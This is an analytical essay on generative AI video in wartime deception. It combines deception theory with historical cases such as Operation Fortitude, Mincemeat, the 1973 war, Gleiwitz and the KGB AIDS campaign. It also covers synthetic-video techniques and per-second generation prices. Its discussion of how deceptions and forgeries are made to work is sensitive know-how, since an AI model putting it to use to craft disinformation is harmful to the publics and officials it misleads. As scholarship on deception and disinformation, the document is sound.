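# Generative Video in Wartime Deception and What Past Information Operations Predict

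## Wartime deception and synthetic video: the basic ideas

Military deception is the practice of making a target believe something false so that the target acts, or fails to act, to the deceiver's advantage. Armies have long used dummy tanks, planted documents, false radio traffic and double agents for this purpose. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and on a much larger scale since 2025, states at war and their supporters have also used synthetic video, meaning video that AI has either generated entirely or altered from real footage. A few seconds of realistic footage now cost less than a dollar. Whether this changes what deception can achieve in war, or only what it costs, depends on what a deception needs in order to work and which of those needs a video generator can supply.

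### The parts of a deception

Deception planners first decide what the enemy should do, then ask what the enemy would have to believe to do it. The U.S. Army's field manual on deception, *FM 3-13.4* (2019), includes a sample objective of making the enemy hold its armoured reserve where it cannot affect the main attack for the first 36 hours. The target is whoever has the authority to move that reserve. The Army warns planners that changing this person's beliefs is not enough, because the plan must lead the person to decide to act or not to act.

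Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig, two scholars at the US Naval Postgraduate School, had made the same distinction decades earlier in a study for the CIA. In *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) separate the immediate aim of conditioning the target's beliefs from the intermediate aim of influencing the target's actions and the ultimate aim of benefiting from those actions. They add that deceptions are often credited with success when they changed only the target's beliefs. This caution is quite relevant to viral video, because its success is usually measured by view counts, which don't show whether viewers believed what they saw.

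The false story follows from the action the deceiver wants the enemy to take. Army planners write it from the enemy's point of view, so that it reads like the enemy's own intelligence estimate. Most of it has to be true. One expert cited by Daniel and colleagues put the proper share of truth at 80 to 90 percent, because a target who can confirm the minor details will tend to explain away the few that do not fit.

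The story reaches the target through channels, such as a spy, a radio intercept, a satellite image, a newspaper or a social media feed. Along each channel, some people collect material, others evaluate it, and gatekeepers decide what the commander sees. A signal may arrive garbled, or the target's analysts may misread it, dismiss it or never pick it up. Deceivers therefore send the same story through several channels. An Allied deception planner wrote in 1944 that an enemy reacts only when a second source confirms the first. The deceiver also has to suppress or discredit whatever contradicts the story, which is the harder job in some wars. In the Second World War, British deceivers had almost complete control of what German intelligence learned from inside Britain, but they never had it in the Mediterranean, where independent German agents kept reporting.

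Feedback is the deceiver's evidence of whether the target has received and believed the story. The British got theirs from decrypted German messages. *In the Mind's Eye* (National Research Council, 1991) describes a simpler arrangement, attributed to the CIA officer James Angleton, in which an outside agent feeds the target false information and a mole inside the target's organisation reports how it was received. Feedback lets the deceiver adjust, prolong or drop the story, but a target who notices the deception can send back false reactions.

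Almost every deception is eventually exposed as events unfold, but the deceiver only needs the target to believe it until they have acted on it. Planners therefore treat the ending as part of the design. U.S. Marine Corps doctrine, for example, lists assessment and termination after the deception events. Whether a debunking is fast enough depends on when the target will decide. A debunking that takes three hours would be early for a decision due next week but is too late if the target decides within the hour.

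### Hiding and showing, confusing and misleading

In 1982 Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, built a classification of deceptions from cases in war and magic, with advice from people including counterespionage officers, poker players and con artists. As the National Research Council describes it, every deception both hides something real and shows something false. A deceiver can hide the real thing by masking (making it invisible), repackaging (making it look like something else) or dazzling (surrounding it with so much confusion that observers cannot pin it down). The deceiver can show something false by mimicking something that exists, inventing something that does not, or decoying attention elsewhere. Whaley fitted every trick on a long list of magic tricks into the nine possible pairings of a way to hide with a way to show, though the Council noted that independent judges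 had yet to try sorting them. He also ranked the ways of hiding as more effective than the ways of showing.

A video generator can be used to show people something false. It can mimic a real person, such as a president saying something they never said, or invent an event, such as an explosion that never happened. It cannot hide an armoured column from a satellite, but it can help with hiding indirectly, because a fake can draw attention away from the real thing and a mass of fakes can bury genuine footage of it.

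Daniel and Herbig sorted deceptions by their effect on the target. One type, which they call ambiguity-increasing or A-type, leaves the target unsure what to believe. Before the 1943 invasion of Sicily, the British threatened several other places around the Mediterranean and simulated two postponements of the fake landings. German officers later testified that they were confused about where and when to expect the attack. A confused target tends to wait for more information or spread its forces thinly. The current Army wording, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, is that the target may delay "until it is too late to prevent friendly mission success". The target doesn't have to fully believe the lies, but they must be plausible and serious enough that it cannot ignore them.

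A misleading (M-type) deception makes the target confident and wrong. Before Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, it passed off the build-up on the border as an exercise connected with the invasion of Britain and played on Stalin's expectation that an ultimatum would precede any attack. The deceiver gains more than by confusing the target, because the target concentrates on one false possibility and leaves the others unguarded. Pure cases are rare because prudent commanders keep reserves for other contingencies. Daniel and colleagues treat misleading and confusing deceptions as ends of a scale. They place Operation Fortitude, the Allied deception about the 1944 landings in France, about three-quarters of the way towards the misleading end. Deceptions meant to mislead often end up only confusing a target that resists the intended conclusion.

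### Propaganda and honest error

Propaganda and deception overlap, but they differ in their aims and methods. Propaganda tries to shift the attitudes of a broad audience. It can be entirely true and need not target a particular decision, whereas deception requires a falsehood and a target with a choice to make. The distinction has legal weight in the United States, where rules bar the armed forces from aiming deception at the American public, Congress or news media, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A single clip can still serve both purposes. A fake scene of soldiers surrendering might encourage viewers on the side that made it and persuade a conscript on the other side not to report for duty.

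Whaley used the word deception only for deliberate misrepresentation, not for unintentional misleading or self-deception. By this definition, someone who shares a generated video of an explosion in the belief that it is real misleads other people but does not deceive them. On social media, hundreds of people who sincerely believe a deceiver's video can share it within an hour. Whether a given post is a deception therefore depends on what the person posting it knew and wanted, which cannot be determined from the video alone.

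### How synthetic video is made

Writers often use "deepfake" for anything an AI system has produced. In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) examined 826 papers and found definitions in 659. Of those, 628 involved transferring one identity onto another, and only 39 covered the creation of wholly artificial people. In discussing war, it is more useful to reserve the word for imitations of a particular real person. A generated video of a missile strike on an anonymous street is then synthetic video but not a deepfake.

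Text-to-video systems can generate a clip from a written description alone. Most current systems use diffusion, which Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* as learning to undo damage. During training, noise gradually corrupts real material, and the model learns to reverse the process one step at a time. To make a new clip, the model starts from noise and removes it in steps, guided by the text. The hard part is keeping frames consistent so that shadows, faces and backgrounds do not drift. Some tools can also animate a still photograph, which lets a user start from a real place.

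To alter real footage, a forger needs the original and usually pictures of the person in varied poses and lighting. A face swap puts one person's face on another's body while preserving the pose and background. Reenactment keeps the person's identity but copies the expressions from someone else's performance. Lip-sync tools change mainly the mouth, to match a new soundtrack. The software finds and aligns the face, generates the new region, blends it in, matches the colours and compresses the file again. Those last steps can remove obvious traces of the edit.

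Voice cloning needs recordings of the speaker, which interviews and speeches supply for any politician or general. The system then turns typed text or another person's words into speech in that voice. Gazis and colleagues single out false command messages as the military use of voice cloning.

### What a clip costs

Google's developer prices in August 2026 give a fair idea of commercial rates for AI video. Veo is Google's video generator, and Gemini Omni Flash generates and edits video.

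| Model and resolution | Price per second | Eight-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Lite, 720p | $0.05 | $0.40 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast, 720p | $0.10 | $0.80 |
| Gemini Omni Flash, 720p | about $0.10 | about $0.80 |
| Veo 3.1 Standard, 720p or 1080p | $0.40 | $3.20 |
| Veo 3.1 Standard, 4K | $0.60 | $4.80 |

The Veo prices include sound. A developer who complained on Google's forum, under the heading *Veo 3.1 Lite pricing shows "$0.05 per video"*, had paid $0.40 for one eight-second clip, or $0.05 a second. Ordinary synthetic speech, which is simpler than a cloned voice, costs about three cents a minute. Neowin reported in *Google Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast models get a price cut* that the price of the full Veo 3 model had earlier fallen from $0.75 to $0.40 a second.

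The video company invideo, in *AI Video Model Pricing (Aug 2026)* (2026), found a roughly seventeenfold spread in per-second rates across vendors. Several services cap clips at eight or fifteen seconds, so a longer scene requires joining clips. At least one model on invideo's list has downloadable weights, so users can run it on their own hardware without a vendor. List prices don't include failed attempts, but a producer who discards nine clips for every one kept still spends only $4 per kept clip on the cheapest Veo model.

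Synthetic video also takes little time to make. On 23 June 2025 Israel struck Evin Prison in Tehran, and within minutes an account on X had posted a grainy clip of an explosion at the entrance. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of a company that detects AI fakes, told CBS News that an AI image-to-video tool may have produced it (*AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say*). If so, someone either prepared the clip before the strike or made and posted it within minutes.

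### Who the targets are

Early expectations focused on imitations of leaders. A 2023 report on deepfakes in international conflict from Brookings, a Washington think tank, listed wartime uses including falsifying orders from military leaders, confusing the public and the armed forces, and lending legitimacy to wars and uprisings. The report predicted that such tactics would often fail and that intelligence services would try them anyway. It proposed that the US government create a formal process for deciding when a deepfake against a high-profile target was worth the risk, modelled on the process it uses for undisclosed software flaws.

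The classic targets of wartime deception are enemy commanders and their troops, who are sent false orders. Deceivers can also target their own superiors. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, assessed that the Russian command had reportedly removed an officer for presenting AI-manipulated videos as proof of advances that never took place (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains*, December 2026). In *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, written for the same institute, Bern (2026) describes Russian sources using generated video to claim control of ground that Russian forces have not seized.

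The same deceptive material often reaches both a country's public and its allies. Experts in identifying AI imagery told Taiwan's Central News Agency that fake war videos were spreading widely on social platforms to suggest collapsing Ukrainian morale and chaos at the front. The agency's *AI造假戰爭影片逼真 俄羅斯藉此動搖烏克蘭士氣* (2026) names Ukrainian civilians and allied countries as the intended audiences. A less obvious target is the analysts who work out what happened from public footage, satellite images and maps. Journalists, courts and governments rely on these analysts, so a fake that fools them gains the analysts' credibility.

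### Three answers to the question

A coordinated network circulated a video of an AI-generated reporter outside Evin Prison. Discussing the network, Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, told CBS News that the technology does only what earlier tools could do, but "cheaper, faster, and at greater scale". On this view, the network, its accounts and its purpose are familiar, and what people know about older campaigns should apply to the new ones.

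Gazis and colleagues focus on how synthetic video affects genuine recordings. They worry that "the credibility of media as evidence is destabilized" in both journalism and military communication. Making a fake takes fewer resources than thoroughly authenticating a real recording. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, authentic footage becomes easier to dismiss, which benefits the people it incriminates. Scholars call this benefit the liar's dividend. Even a fake that fools nobody, or that fact-checkers expose within an hour, can add to the damage. Counting only successful deceptions would, on this account, miss most of the harm.

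Others fear that synthetic media could help start a nuclear war. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, begins with the false alarm of 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system wrongly indicated an American nuclear attack. Dumbacher argues that American warning systems are not ready for AI. The Ukrainian media watchdog Detector Media, summarising the article in *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat*, attributes the danger to the combination of automated warning systems with convincing fake video, images and audio at a critical moment when leaders must decide. A related essay, which the Genetic Literacy Project republished as *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), places the risk earlier in a crisis, when synthetic content can influence the first assessments that reach decision-makers.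 In these scenarios, a fake might cause catastrophe by deceiving just one official with the power to launch.

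## How enemy commanders are deceived

Operation Fortitude South is the best-documented deception of an enemy command. In 1944 the Allies used it to persuade Germany that their main invasion of France would come at the Pas-de-Calais, the coast nearest to England, rather than in Normandy, where they planned to land. British files record the information the Allies fed to Germany, and decrypted messages and captured German papers show how German commanders interpreted it.

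### Operation Fortitude South

The Allies wanted the German Fifteenth Army to stay near Calais both before and after the Normandy landings. According to English Heritage's *D-Day’s Bodyguard*, they planned for German commanders to mistake the landings for a diversion and keep waiting for the main attack from Dover.

Hitler and almost all his senior advisers already thought the Pas-de-Calais was the most likely landing place, and the Allies knew this from decrypted German messages. The planners could build on this belief, but their false story had to include an army big enough to land there.

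The First US Army Group, or FUSAG, was a fictitious army supposedly camped in Kent and Essex. Brent Douglas Dyck, writing for Warfare History Network, puts its supposed strength at 11 divisions and 150,000 men. Christopher Turner, a former CIA officer who writes about wartime espionage, describes it as little more than an organisational chart. The Allies named General George Patton as its commander because the Germans rated him highly and expected him to lead the invasion. In late April, German intelligence still believed that Omar Bradley commanded FUSAG, which was a problem for the deception because Bradley was preparing the real landings. In May, two double agents, spies whom Germany trusted but Britain controlled, reported that Patton had taken over. One of them placed Patton's headquarters near Ascot, about 92 miles from Bradley's in Bristol.

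That agent was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. Pujol had invented a network of at least 27 sub-agents, by HistoryNet's count, and the Germans paid for all of them. Paul Brannan and Patricia Schmaltz, two US Army majors, describe one of his methods in *A Bodyguard of Lies* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). Pujol and his British handlers sent accurate information about troops too late for the Germans to act on it, which built his reputation with little military harm to the Allies. In the five months before D-Day he sent about 500 reports. Turner thinks this volume left German analysts less time to check each one. The analysts also had to piece FUSAG together themselves from scattered reports, and Turner argues that they would have been suspicious if the Allies had leaked the whole picture at once.

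Other channels carried the same story. Radio operators used Morse code to send blocks of random words that IBM machines had generated, so that German listeners would think they were hearing the encrypted traffic of real units. Allied bombers struck the Pas-de-Calais more heavily than Normandy. They still bombed Normandy because the Germans would not expect the Allies to reveal their main target by attacking it alone. Crews also put up dummy tanks, aircraft and 160-foot landing craft.

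The dummies are the most famous part of Fortitude but probably contributed the least to the deception. The Germans glimpsed a few of the dummy landing craft from a distance but, according to Turner, never saw any of the other mock-ups, because heavy losses in early 1944 had left the Luftwaffe unable to fly useful reconnaissance over Britain. The dummies did provide a backdrop for visits by Patton and other dignitaries, and some insurance in case the British had missed a spy.

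The harder task began after the Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June. In the early hours of 9 June, Pujol, codenamed Garbo, sent the Germans a long radio message arguing that the landings were a diversion. Liberation Trilogy's *A Bodyguard of Lies* relates that he told them FUSAG's invasion "could come at any moment" and that the waiting units included two nonexistent American divisions, the 21st Airborne and the 59th Infantry. On 10 June the German high command cancelled the move of the 1st SS Panzer Division to Normandy. According to Turner, as many as 22 divisions stayed near Calais for several weeks, and Daniel and colleagues note that powerful forces were still there six weeks after D-Day. On 29 July, as the Allies were breaking out of Normandy, Germany awarded Pujol the Iron Cross.

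### How much Fortitude caused

The historian Mary Kathryn Barbier argues in *D-Day Deception* that other factors contributed at least as much as Operation Fortitude to the Allied victory in Normandy, and that the Allies could have won without the deception. She thinks the habit of exaggerating Fortitude's effect draws attention away from the technical and military reasons the Germans failed. HistoryNet, citing her book, also questions the usual claim that Garbo's reports kept the Fifteenth Army at Calais.

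The German divisions might have stayed even without the Allies' false reports, because German commanders had independently expected a landing at Calais. They were also less certain than is popularly believed. A German intelligence brief of 5 June still showed considerable doubt about the invasion, and Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, who was strengthening the coastal defences, remained wary about the Normandy beaches.

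Those who argue that Fortitude worked can cite German documents. The case study *Fortitude South* notes that Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, cited Garbo's reports in accounts of his meetings with the head of the high command, and that decrypted messages confirmed the agents' influence. The German expectation of a landing at Calais also explains the deployment on 5 June much better than the deployment in July. By July, German units in Normandy had sent back reliable reports of the size of the force they were fighting. A second landing was credible only if the Allies had a second army, and the evidence for most of that army came from double agents and radio operators working for the Allies.

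There is therefore a fairly good case that Fortitude prolonged the German wait. Barbier may well be right on the separate question of whether the landings would have failed without it.

### A letter on a corpse

Operation Mincemeat depended on a few letters. In April 1943, a British submarine released a corpse dressed as a Royal Marines officer into the sea near Huelva, in southern Spain. Letters in the corpse's briefcase implied that the Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia, when their real target was Sicily. The main letter was barely a forgery, since the British general Archibald Nye wrote it himself, to another real general.

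Getting the letter to German intelligence in a way that looked like an accident was harder than writing it. The British chose Huelva because an active German agent there was well connected with Spanish officials. As a neutral country, Spain could be expected to return the papers, and it did so after letting the Germans copy them. British examiners found that the envelopes had been opened, and decrypted messages then showed that the story had reached the German command. *Cover and Deception* records that the German High Command accepted the documents as authentic.

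*Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969) showed that planting false papers for an enemy to find was an ancient trick, though some early writers had assumed it would work only once. British deceivers named it the haversack ruse after an incident before the Third Battle of Gaza in 1917, when an officer let false papers fall into Turkish hands. The Roman writer Frontinus credited Philip of Macedon with a version from around 340 BC.

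Whaley also found ten cases in which a defender obtained detailed documents about an attacker's plans. The attacker had planted five of these sets, and the defenders believed all five. The other five were genuine and had been lost by accident, and the defenders dismissed four of them. Ten cases are too few to support a general rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a deceiver writes the document to suit its reader and chooses how it will arrive, while a genuine plan may contradict what the reader expects.

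### False alarms before October 1973

Egypt deceived Israel in 1973 mostly with real troops. It repeatedly called up reservists and moved forces towards the Suez Canal for exercises, then sent them home. In May the build-up led Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, to order a partial mobilisation, which was expensive because Israel's army consists largely of reservists. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had considered war unlikely, and when no attack came, his judgement carried more weight.

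Egypt began another exercise at the start of October. Israeli analysts saw the troops and bridging equipment, but they had seen similar activity before. They also believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft capable of striking Israeli airfields, and an exercise was consistent with that belief. Israel ordered a general mobilisation only on the morning of 6 October, a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

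Repeated exercises made the warning signs less informative, so no one had to hide the army or fake a picture of it. If an army masses at a border only before it attacks, seeing it there is close to proof that an attack is coming. But after a year of exercises, troops at the canal were nearly as likely in peacetime as on the eve of war, so analysts could infer little from seeing them.

Whaley had already measured the same effect in *Stratagem*, which appeared before this war. False alarms preceded 17 of the 102 operations that surprised the defender, compared with 3 of the 61 that did not. In at least five of the 17, some of the earlier warnings had been correct when sent, but the attacker then postponed. About 44 percent of the operations in Whaley's collection started late. Postponements discredited excellent sources, including Richard Sorge, the Soviet spy in Tokyo, just before their most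 important warnings. Ordinary delays can therefore help a deceiver wear down a warning system.

### Whaley's count of surprise attacks

Individual cases like these cannot show how often deception works. Whaley tried to find out by searching the published histories of 16 wars between 1914 and 1968. He listed all 68 cases he could find of strategic surprise or deception at the opening of a war, campaign or major battle. He added 47 smaller tactical examples and, for comparison, 53 operations that involved neither surprise nor deception.

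Whaley coded an operation as deception if the attacker intended to deceive and as surprise if the defender failed to predict the attack, so it could count as one without the other. He also scored the intensity of each surprise from zero to five by how many aspects of the attack, such as its place, time and strength, surprised the defender.

Of the 56 strategic deceptions in his main table, 49 achieved surprise. Attackers who achieved surprise had much lower losses. The table below leaves out the most extreme tenth of cases, mainly because a few mass surrenders would otherwise dominate the averages.

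| Type of operation | Number | Attacker's casualties to defender's |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise with deception | 59 | 1 to 6.3 |
| Surprise without deception | 20 | 1 to 2.0 |
| Deception without surprise | 5 | 1 to 1.3 |
| Neither | 40 | 1 to 1.1 |

Attackers lost about 60 percent of the 59 operations that involved no surprise, compared with 2 percent of the 50 in which surprise was intense.

Whaley found fake documents in only eight operations, compared with feints (troop movements that simulate an attack) in 49 and dummy installations in 44. Attackers who used feints or diversionary attacks tended to face a thinner defence at the real point of attack, but using more than two brought only a slight further advantage.

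Whaley's method of collecting cases probably makes deception look more effective than it is. Only six of the cases were already labelled as deceptions when he found them. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, he explained that about halfway through the research he began looking closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise. That search would find deceptions behind successful surprises more readily than deceptions that failed, which historians often have no reason to mention. Whaley acknowledged that operations with neither surprise nor deception were badly under-represented, and that his figures could not prove causation, since generals who like deception might be better generals. About 60 percent of the strategic cases come from the Second World War. His figure of 49 out of 56 is best read as evidence that deception has often accompanied surprise, not as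 the odds that a commander's deception will work.

### The deception maxims

Around 1980 the CIA sponsored a study called *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, which collected practitioners' rules of thumb and compared them with historical cases and research in psychology. The best known of these rules is Magruder's principle, that it is easier to strengthen a belief the target already holds than to change it. It is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general who tricked Union forces during the Peninsula campaign of 1862 (Mick Ryan and Peter Singer, *Ukraine and the future of deception in war*, Defense One).

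In the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein expected the American-led coalition to attack Kuwait directly and from the sea. *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025), a Small Wars Journal article by Michael Posey and Chase Metcalf of the US Army War College, describes how the coalition encouraged this belief with amphibious rehearsals, fake radio traffic, inflatable decoys and boasts to reporters about the Marines. Meanwhile, two army corps moved west across the desert. Iraqi observers noticed extra fuel convoys, bridging equipment and new tent complexes, but their superiors attributed these to routine rotations or exercises.

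Even a well-supported deception can fail when it conflicts with what the target already believes. In 1943 the Allies threatened Norway with a largely fictitious British Fourth Army. They gave it radio traffic, football results and wedding announcements in local newspapers. German intelligence accepted that the army existed but correctly judged that the Allies were unable to invade Norway that year. The deception still had some effect, because the Germans went on overestimating the number of divisions in Britain. Brannan and Schmaltz suggest in Small Wars Journal that this may have helped keep 13 German divisions in Norway in 1944.

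A second maxim is named after R. V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer in the Second World War. It holds that a target is harder to deceive when it has more channels for checking a story, but more likely to believe the story when the deceiver controls more of those channels. Adding channels therefore helps the deceiver only if it can also deal with the independent ones, as Britain nearly could in 1944, when it controlled every German spy in the country.

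Few governments could arrange such conditions now. Brannan and Schmaltz point out that a decoy tank is much less effective once people have posted selfies with it. They also describe two supposed Ukrainian brigades, the 88th Mechanized and the 13th Jager, which appeared on Facebook in early 2023 with photographs of soldiers and equipment. Journalists found the numbering odd and asked the Ukrainian General Staff, which said no such units existed. The pages may have been a psychological operation, a fraud or the work of real soldiers with unofficial badges. Whoever made them had no trouble producing the pictures, but a single enquiry cast doubt on the units.

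The study also advises deceivers to save a trusted channel for an occasion important enough to justify losing it, and to make the target work for the false information. People who have paid or worked for a secret have a reason to defend it to their superiors. German intelligence paid Pujol's network several hundred thousand dollars and had to coax the Mincemeat letters out of Spanish officials. A video on a public feed lacks this advantage because anyone can see it.

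### Kursk in 2024 and Iran in 2025

On 6 August 2024 Ukrainian forces crossed into Russia's Kursk region and surprised the weak Russian units there. Ukraine needed Russia to leave that stretch of border thinly defended, so, according to Posey and Metcalf, it had spread the false message that it would be incapable of an offensive before 2025. The message was easy to believe because Russia was advancing in the Donbas that summer and Ukraine was short of ammunition.

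Most of the effort went into hiding the real operation. Only a handful of senior officers helped plan it. Units moved into the area under the pretext of training or exchanging equipment, and long-standing rumours that Russia itself might attack there made the movement look less suspicious. Once the operation began, Ukrainian air defences and electronic warfare kept Russian commanders from seeing clearly what was happening.

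Ryan and Singer add in Defense One that Ukraine used "social-media misdirection", which they count among its novel tools. They don't describe it, and neither account mentions synthetic video or audio. The misdirection could conceivably have included a generated clip, but the surprise can be explained without one, because the main false claim was that Ukraine was too weak to attack, and genuine news reports already supported it.

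In June 2025, the United States used real aircraft as a decoy. On the night of the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, a group of B-2 bombers flew west over the Pacific while seven others flew east towards Iran with as little radio traffic as possible. Amateur flight trackers and news organisations noticed the westbound bombers and reported a possible deployment to Guam. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at a briefing on 22 June that the westbound group had been a decoy and that very few planners had known about it. Two days before the strikes, the White House had said that President Trump would decide within two weeks whether to attack. That statement may have been part of the deception, or it may have been true at the time.

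Caine reported that Iranian fighters had not taken off and that Iran's surface-to-air missile systems did not appear to have detected the bombers. This is weak evidence that Iranian commanders believed the decoy, because Israel had been attacking Iran's air defences for more than a week. Caine did not mention synthetic media when he described the operation, and Small Wars Journal mentions only that deception helped conceal where and when the bombers would strike.

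### What limited each operation

Making the false material was rarely the main difficulty. Whaley estimated that the deceptions for the 1944 invasion of France took perhaps 2,000 people, many of them part-time and none front-line combat troops, along with some wood, canvas, paint and scrap aluminium. This was very little for an invasion of that size. But Whaley finished his research shortly before Britain and the United States began opening their secret files on wartime deception. His estimate leaves out the years Britain spent catching German spies and building up Garbo's reputation, as well as the codebreaking that the deceivers used to see how well they were doing.

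Operation Fortitude was limited mainly by the need to reach the Germans through channels they trusted and to learn what they believed. A cheaper way of making dummy tanks would have changed very little, because hardly any Germans saw them. Operation Mincemeat was limited by the need to get its forged letter to the Germans. A better forgery would not have helped if the Spanish authorities had returned the briefcase unopened.

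In 1973 Egypt easily reached its audience, because Israeli soldiers could watch the exercises from across the canal. It could also judge the effect by whether Israel mobilised. But producing the false signal took a lot of effort, because Egypt had to call up and move thousands of men again and again. The decoy over the Pacific also took substantial resources, because bombers and tankers had to fly the route. Flight trackers then spread the news for free. Judging by the public evidence, American planners had more trouble telling whether their deception had worked, because an Iranian commander would have done nothing whether he believed the decoy or had lost his radar.

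At Kursk, Ukraine's main difficulty was keeping its assembling brigades secret. It had a believable story of its own weakness and could watch for Russian reinforcements, but one convincing report of the brigades could have ruined the plan. Generated video could have added to that story but would not have hidden the brigades.

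## How forgeries and staged events moved publics and allies before AI

Deceivers who target a public or a foreign government seldom know their target as well as the British knew the German command in 1944, and they rarely have decrypted messages to show whether a parliament believed their story. Historians have a similar problem, because speeches show which reasons politicians gave for a decision but not always which ones moved them. Timing settles some cases, because a false story can't change a decision that the people responsible have already made, though it can still help them justify it to others.

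### A pretext for invading Poland

On the evening of 31 August 1939, men from the SD, the SS intelligence service, posed as Polish insurgents and seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border. They tied up the staff, connected an emergency microphone and began to read a proclamation in Polish. Germany invaded Poland the next morning.

The Gleiwitz broadcast failed, according to Sodel's *Prowokacja gliwicka. Od wojny w eterze do wojny światowej* (2026). Listeners heard only the opening words, which announced that the station was in Polish hands, and the officials waiting by their radios in Berlin heard nothing. The SD also left a body as evidence. Sodel identifies the victim as Franciszek Honiok, a German citizen of Polish nationality whom the Gestapo had arrested, drugged and brought to the station.

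Alfred Naujocks, who led the raid, explained its purpose in an affidavit for the Nuremberg trial, reproduced by PHDN, a French website that documents Nazi crimes. He recalled that Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the SD, told him the foreign press and German propaganda needed "actual proof" of Polish attacks. Heydrich added that he expected Germany to attack Poland within days. Hitler had decided to attack well before the raid. On 22 August he promised his generals a propagandist cause for war, "never mind whether it be plausible or not", according to unsigned notes of his speech, which PHDN also reproduces. He then ordered the invasion for 26 August and called it off only the evening before.

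In *Der Überfall auf den Sender Gleiwitz im Jahre 1939*, the German historian Jürgen Runzheimer concluded that the raid on the Gleiwitz radio station didn't start the war or convince foreign powers that Poland had started it. Hitler told the Reichstag on 1 September that there had been 14 border incidents overnight, three of them very serious, but he didn't mention Gleiwitz. German newspapers covered the raid prominently, but the authorities never published a photograph of the dead man, his name or the results of an investigation. Britain and France declared war on Germany on 3 September.

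It is harder to tell how many Germans believed the story, but the invasion did not depend on that. Naujocks signed his affidavit in November 1945, after Germany had lost the war. Exposure came too late to stop the invasion, but it did reverse the raid's propaganda value. As Runzheimer observed, the raid that German propagandists had offered as proof of their leaders' honesty became almost a symbol of those leaders' lack of scruple.

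### The incubator testimony

On 10 October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old girl who gave her name only as Nayirah spoke to the Congressional Human Rights Caucus. She said she had volunteered at a Kuwaiti hospital and seen Iraqi soldiers take premature babies out of incubators and leave them to die on the floor. The caucus chairmen said they were withholding her full name to protect her family in Kuwait. They did not tell the audience that her father was Kuwait's ambassador to the United States.

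The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton helped arrange her appearance. Its client, Citizens for a Free Kuwait, looked like a citizens' group but got nearly all its money from the Kuwaiti government. The firm filmed the hearing and sent the footage to television stations, and millions of Americans saw parts of it on the news. The footage was a genuine recording of a girl giving false testimony, so an analyst checking it for tampering would have found none.

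Others then made the story more credible. Amnesty International reported in December that more than 300 premature babies had died in this way, and President George H. W. Bush repeated the story in several speeches. Seven senators cited it when they argued for war. On 12 January 1991 the Senate authorised the use of force by 52 votes to 47, so the resolution would have failed if three of its supporters had voted against it.

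That margin is the main reason to think the testimony may have changed a decision. But a senator who already intended to vote for war had good reason to quote the most moving story available, and it would be hard to show that any of the seven would have voted no without it. Iraq really had invaded Kuwait, and its soldiers had killed, raped and tortured civilians there. By January, Bush had sent several hundred thousand troops to the Gulf, and the UN Security Council had authorised force if Iraq did not withdraw. Bush later wrote that he would have ordered the attack even if Congress had voted against it. If so, the US would have gone to war without the story, even if the story decided the vote. The evidence fits better with senators using the story to justify their votes than with the story persuading them, though it doesn't rule out either.

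Journalists reached Kuwaiti hospitals after the fighting ended. In March 1991, doctors there told ABC News that babies had died because many of the staff had fled, and that they knew of no mass theft of incubators. Amnesty withdrew its support for the story the following month. In January 1992, ten months after the war ended, the journalist John MacArthur revealed in the *New York Times* who Nayirah's father was, which embarrassed those who had promoted her testimony.

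### The Soviet campaign about AIDS

In September 1985 the KGB cabled Bulgarian intelligence that it wanted foreigners to believe AIDS had come from secret American experiments with biological weapons. The Soviet campaign was not aimed at a single vote or order. In the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*, the historians Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring call the cable the earliest archival evidence of the campaign's launch, though the story had appeared two years earlier.

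On 17 July 1983 the Indian newspaper *Patriot*, a known outlet for KGB disinformation, printed an anonymous letter supposedly from a well-known American scientist. The writer claimed that the Pentagon had developed the AIDS germ at Fort Detrick, an army research centre in Maryland, and warned that similar experiments in Pakistan could bring the disease to India.

Soviet campaigns normally began far from Moscow. Thomas Boghardt explains in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2009) that the KGB typically placed a story outside the Soviet bloc, often through an anonymous letter or a newspaper in a developing country. Soviet media could then repeat it and cite the foreign source. The Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* did this on 30 October 1985 in an article headed "Panic in the West". The article cited the *Patriot* letter as support, according to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver*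 (2023).

Parts of the story were true. The US Army had worked on biological weapons at Fort Detrick. In 1966 army personnel had released a supposedly harmless substance in the New York subway to study how an attack might spread. American journalists and congressional investigators had uncovered much of this work in the 1970s. Boghardt quotes Ladislav Bittman, a former Czechoslovak disinformation officer, who said that every such message must "at least partially correspond to reality or generally accepted views". This resembles Magruder's principle of building on existing beliefs. In Africa, the KGB could also exploit resentment at Western suggestions that the disease had started there.

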